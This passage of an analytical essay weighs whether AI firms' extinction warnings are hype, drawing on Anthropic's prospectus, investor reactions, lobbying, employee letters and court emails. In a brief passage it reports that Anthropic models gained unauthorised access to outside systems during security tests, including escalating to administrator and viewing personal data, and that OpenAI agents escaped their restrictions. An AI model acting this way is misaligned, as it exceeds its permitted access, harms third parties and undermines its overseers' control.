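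Waiting a few months for a better price is weak evidence of whether someone fears extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 10% over ten years, spread evenly, expects about a 1% risk in any one year, and waiting makes sense at those odds.

### The warning in the prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have a legal incentive to disclose risks in a prospectus, so the warning may not be the confession that many people take it to be.

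A company selling shares to the American public has to describe the material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would think important. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement leaves out a material fact, even if the company can prove it was careful. Courts also tend to protect optimistic forecasts that come with specific warnings. A company can therefore lose a lot of money by leaving out a risk, but almost none by including one that never happens.

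Suppose Anthropic's lawyers see a 1% chance that an AI disaster will lead to a shareholder lawsuit, and think a clear warning would save $5 billion in damages (both figures are invented). The warning is then worth $50 million to the company. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, so including the warning benefits the company unless it lowers the share price by more than 0.06%, or about five cents on an $83 share. No shareholders would survive extinction to sue, but the warning also covers smaller disasters. Including it would make sense whether a company privately put the chance of extinction at 0.01% or 25%.

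The State of AI argues the opposite. It says Anthropic risked little by talking about existential risk for five years, because doing so set the company apart from rivals, whereas a prospectus is a legal statement made under liability. A prospectus does carry liability, but that liability falls much more heavily on omitting a risk than on overstating one. A warning in a prospectus therefore deserves more trust than an advertisement when it reveals an awkward fact, but not when it describes something that might happen one day.

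Anthropic's prospectus words its warning cautiously. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) quotes the full sentence, which says that "concerns have been raised" inside the company and elsewhere that sufficiently advanced systems could pose such risks if developers don't use appropriate safeguards. Someone who dismissed those concerns could still agree that they had been raised. Anthropic gives no probability and doesn't say whether it shares the concerns. thezvi noted that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice.

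If talk of AI danger were hype, we would expect a more vivid document than this one. It is closer to what we would expect if money made people play danger down, or if lawyers were being as cautious as usual. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had already raised the question in September of how they would phrase the danger.

The length of the warnings is poor evidence too. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. It takes up 93 pages, against 38 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But the next longest section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, is from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, a technology hardly anyone considers an existential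 threat. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common.

Anthropic was more informative about things that had already happened. According to Mills, it disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and looked at somebody's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. The company can't treat a break-in as hypothetical once it has happened, and other people can check its account. The incidents are evidence about how well Anthropic controls its current models, and readers can weigh that evidence without knowing anyone's motives.

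Other companies face the same law and use much milder words. In their annual reports for 2024, Alphabet warned that AI could raise ethical and legal problems that harm its brands, Meta warned that its AI projects might not succeed, and Nvidia warned that disputes over responsible use could damage its reputation. None of them mentioned extinction. But Hassabis, who runs Alphabet's AI laboratory, had signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so his employer's report isn't a guide to his opinion.

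Anthropic may have had less choice. Its chief executive had been quoting double-digit odds in public for three years, and leaving them out of the filing would have helped any shareholder who later sued. If so, the prospectus repeats his earlier warnings for legal reasons and adds almost no evidence beyond them.

OpenAI has not yet published its prospectus, which would make a useful comparison. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and has since postponed the listing until the first half of 2027. Money is a likelier reason for the delay than caution about safety, since OpenAI has also cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion after weak interest, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para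 captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) adds that worries about AI spending had made the whole market less receptive.

### Whether investors reward fear

The hype accusation assumes that investors will pay more for a company that frightens them. A reporter asked some investors about this in September 2026, the week Coxon resigned. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said that investors weren't asking whether a company might end civilisation, according to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. But Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought such talk was "what you want" when promoting a share sale, because if AI is dangerous enough, governments and companies will have to buy it to defend themselves.

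Singh's remark is the most direct support for the hype accusation. But Sarma's answer counts against it, because a warning that investors ignore can't raise the price. The investor Paul Kedrosky said opinions were "all over the map", and that some feared the talk would backfire and lead the White House to take a share of the company. Mark Malek of the brokerage Siebert worried far more about an ordinary failure, like the faulty software update that wiped out much of the security company CrowdStrike's value.

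Investors have a good reason to ignore the risk of extinction even if they think it is large. If AI kills everyone, an Anthropic share will be worth nothing to its owner, but so will a government bond or a house. thezvi makes this point about Anthropic's shares and its debt. The possibility lowers the value of everything equally, so it gives nobody a reason to prefer one investment to another. A buyer who puts extinction at 20% and one who puts it at zero could therefore pay the same price, and we can't infer from their calm which of them is right.

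The first day's trading is no better as a test. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, a gain of 17%, according to DMNews, which cites the company's filing and CNBC. The wider market fell by more than 2% that day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Ritter's records of American offerings since 1980 show an average first-day gain of nearly a fifth, so Anthropic's was ordinary and doesn't show that investors dismissed the warnings of catastrophe or welcomed them. The warnings had also been public for over three weeks when the company set the price, and buyers had already taken them into account.

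Over the next two weeks the shares fell below $83 and then rose to 45% above that price (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, 2026). They closed at nearly $121 on 3 December (dpa-AFX, *'WSJ': OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*). The prospectus didn't change during that time. Swings that large would hide the effect of a single warning.

A better test would collect many warnings and measure how the shares moved on each day compared with the rest of the market. If the shares typically move 2.5% a day for unrelated reasons and a warning adds 0.5%, researchers would need about 200 warnings to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. They would also have to leave out days with other news, such as the launch of a new model. Coxon's warning couldn't be included because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares when he posted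 it.

The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi did a similar study of bonds and found that long-term American interest rates fell around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. In a simple economic model, people who come to expect either a huge boom or the end of the world have less reason to save, so rates should rise. The fall suggests that the releases made bond traders think such extremes less likely, or expect slower growth. But this result concerns traders' beliefs about the technology, so it doesn't show whether a chief executive can sell more shares by making frightening claims about it.

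### The critics' charge of hypocrisy

At least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety joined the day before the shares began trading. It accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to court investors and employees while weakening its pledges. The signatories agree on little else. They include Yampolskiy, whose risk estimate is 99% or more; Marcus, who doubts that superintelligence is near; and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who campaigns for faster progress.

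People with such different estimates can all accept the accusation, so it doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. Some signatories have stakes of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, a rival, and several others run organisations that rely on concern about AI.

The physicist Max Tegmark seems to accuse Anthropic's leaders of strategic misstatement. He said they warn in public about uncontrollable systems, "but in private, they are pedal to the metal", and boast to investors about their advantage, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). But the public filing that contains Anthropic's warnings also contains the boast, describing a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps to build the next. The two claims are also compatible, since a technology can be both very profitable and very dangerous. The conduct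 Tegmark describes is reckless if the warnings are true, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic's leaders disbelieve them.

The weakened pledges are a more promising test, because keeping a promise to stop would cost the company money. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. The newsletter writer itbb argues in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* that the company loosened its policy in steps and that "every step happened at a higher valuation". The February change came in the same month that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

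But Anthropic's valuation rose at almost every funding round, so anything it did twice, including hiring safety researchers, would have happened at a higher valuation the second time. Showing that money caused the changes would require a period when the valuation fell and the policy tightened. Fear of being overtaken explains the February change at least as well, and people can have that fear without thinking the danger has shrunk.

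Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June, days after filing to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its competitors agreed and somebody could enforce it. Such an offer requires little of the company until others accept it. According to thezvi, Anthropic won't slow down alone, and its business plan depends on self-improvement. At the Nasdaq opening bell, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that each system was safe.

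Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, thezvi reports. Outside shareholders will therefore find it hard to overrule them. If Anthropic releases a model that its own staff think unsafe, it won't be able to say that outside shareholders outvoted the founders.

### Laws and campaign money

If the regulatory-capture version of the hype accusation is right, leading companies should support safety laws, particularly laws that burden small rivals. Three cases in California and New York can be used to test this.

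California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train and allowed the state to sue developers. Meta, OpenAI and Google opposed it in 2024. Anthropic asked for changes, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported it, although his AI company would have had to comply.

A milder law, SB 53, passed in 2025 with Anthropic's endorsement, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. New York's RAISE Act followed that December. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had criticised an early draft, but Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final version.

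This fits the prediction badly. The market leader opposed the strictest bill, and the bills exempted most small companies, while a company hoping to crush start-ups would have wanted rules that fell on them. SB 1047 based its exemption on the cost of training, and the two later laws placed their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Ng's complaint is most defensible for open models, because Meta, which released them, was large enough to fall under SB 1047.

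The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting oversight. In one documented case, in July 2024, Anthropic asked California's legislators to bar the state from suing over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred, and to rely on liability afterwards. That is an odd request from a company whose chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 10–25%, because liability can't deter a disaster that no court would survive. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, and that rigid rules might entrench bad ones. Someone could believe this whether they sincerely feared catastrophe or mainly wanted fewer lawsuits.

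Campaign spending shows the same pattern as the lobbying. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. By February 2026, Meta was preparing to spend about $65 million on friendly candidates. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. By these figures, the side that wants lighter rules had more than nine times as much money.

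The industry's spending to defeat politicians who take extinction risk seriously suggests that fear of extinction doesn't lead to laws the industry likes. The spending shows that the industry dislikes regulation, but not that its executives think the risk is low, since an executive who puts it at 5% might still think that state laws would make matters worse. Anthropic's gift wasn't much of a sacrifice, since it was less than 0.1% of the $30 billion the company raised in the same month.

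### Employees' letters and pauses

Employees who contradict their employer take a risk that its lobbyists don't. In September 2024 more than 100 current and former staff of AI companies publicly supported SB 1047, including some from companies that opposed the bill. "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter in favour of pacing AI development, drew more than 1,100 signatures.

If working for an AI company made people unable to see the danger, there should be few such signatures. But the letter isn't evidence of what most employees think. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 staff by the end of September, thezvi notes, so the signatories would have been about a fifth of its staff even if they had all worked there. Signing was also less risky than signing the 2024 letter. Having many other signatories gave each person some protection, and those at Anthropic were asking for something close to what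 their own company had floated the month before. A signature is most informative when the person's managers disagree and their shares would lose value in a slowdown, but a list of names doesn't include that information.

A company gives up more by pausing its work than by signing a letter. In 2026 OpenAI halted some of its training after its agents escaped their restrictions, and it shelved a model it had planned to release in October. These decisions are evidence against the claim that AI companies only talk about danger.

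The delays are easy to explain without any risk of extinction. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times. If the shelved model would have raised sales by a tenth (an invented figure), a two-month delay would have cost OpenAI a little over $800 million. That would have been worth it to avoid a 1% chance of an accident costing the company $83 billion, which is less than 7% of the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking. An executive who saw no chance of extinction could have made the same decision for fear of hacked customers and lawsuits. Zuckerberg gave roughly this argument for Meta's own delay.

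A less admirable possibility is that OpenAI lost little money by shelving a disappointing model. GPT-6.2, the model it did release, had a lacklustre debut, and revenue was roughly the same as two months earlier. Nobody outside the company knows whether the shelved model would have sold better. OpenAI paused in response to things that had already gone wrong. A pause would be better evidence of fear of extinction if a company stopped work on a popular and well-behaved product because of what its successors might do.

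### Messages released in court

Private messages are the natural place to look for evidence that someone has lied publicly. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped found, has made a number of these messages public.

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress". Both men had already warned about AI in public, and they sound just as worried in these emails. If they had invented the danger for an audience, we would expect at least a little joking about it in private.

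But private messages can be sales pitches too. Altman was writing to a billionaire who was known to fear AI and whose money would help start the laboratory. An email to someone with nothing to offer would be better evidence. Each side in a lawsuit also chooses to make public the messages that embarrass the other.

One of the emails does show a gap between public and private reasons. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to his co-founders that the company could become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. He added that sharing everything was still the best strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." A month earlier, OpenAI had announced itself as a laboratory that would share its work for everyone's benefit, without mentioning that openness would help it recruit. No equally clear evidence has emerged of a gap between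 the founders' public and private estimates of extinction risk.

The lawsuit also made public Brockman's diary, in which he asked himself in 2017 what would take him to $1 billion. The entry shows that he was thinking about money, but he wasn't writing about how dangerous AI was. A diary could show that he was lying about the risk only if it contained an estimate that differed from his public one, and it wouldn't reveal self-deception.
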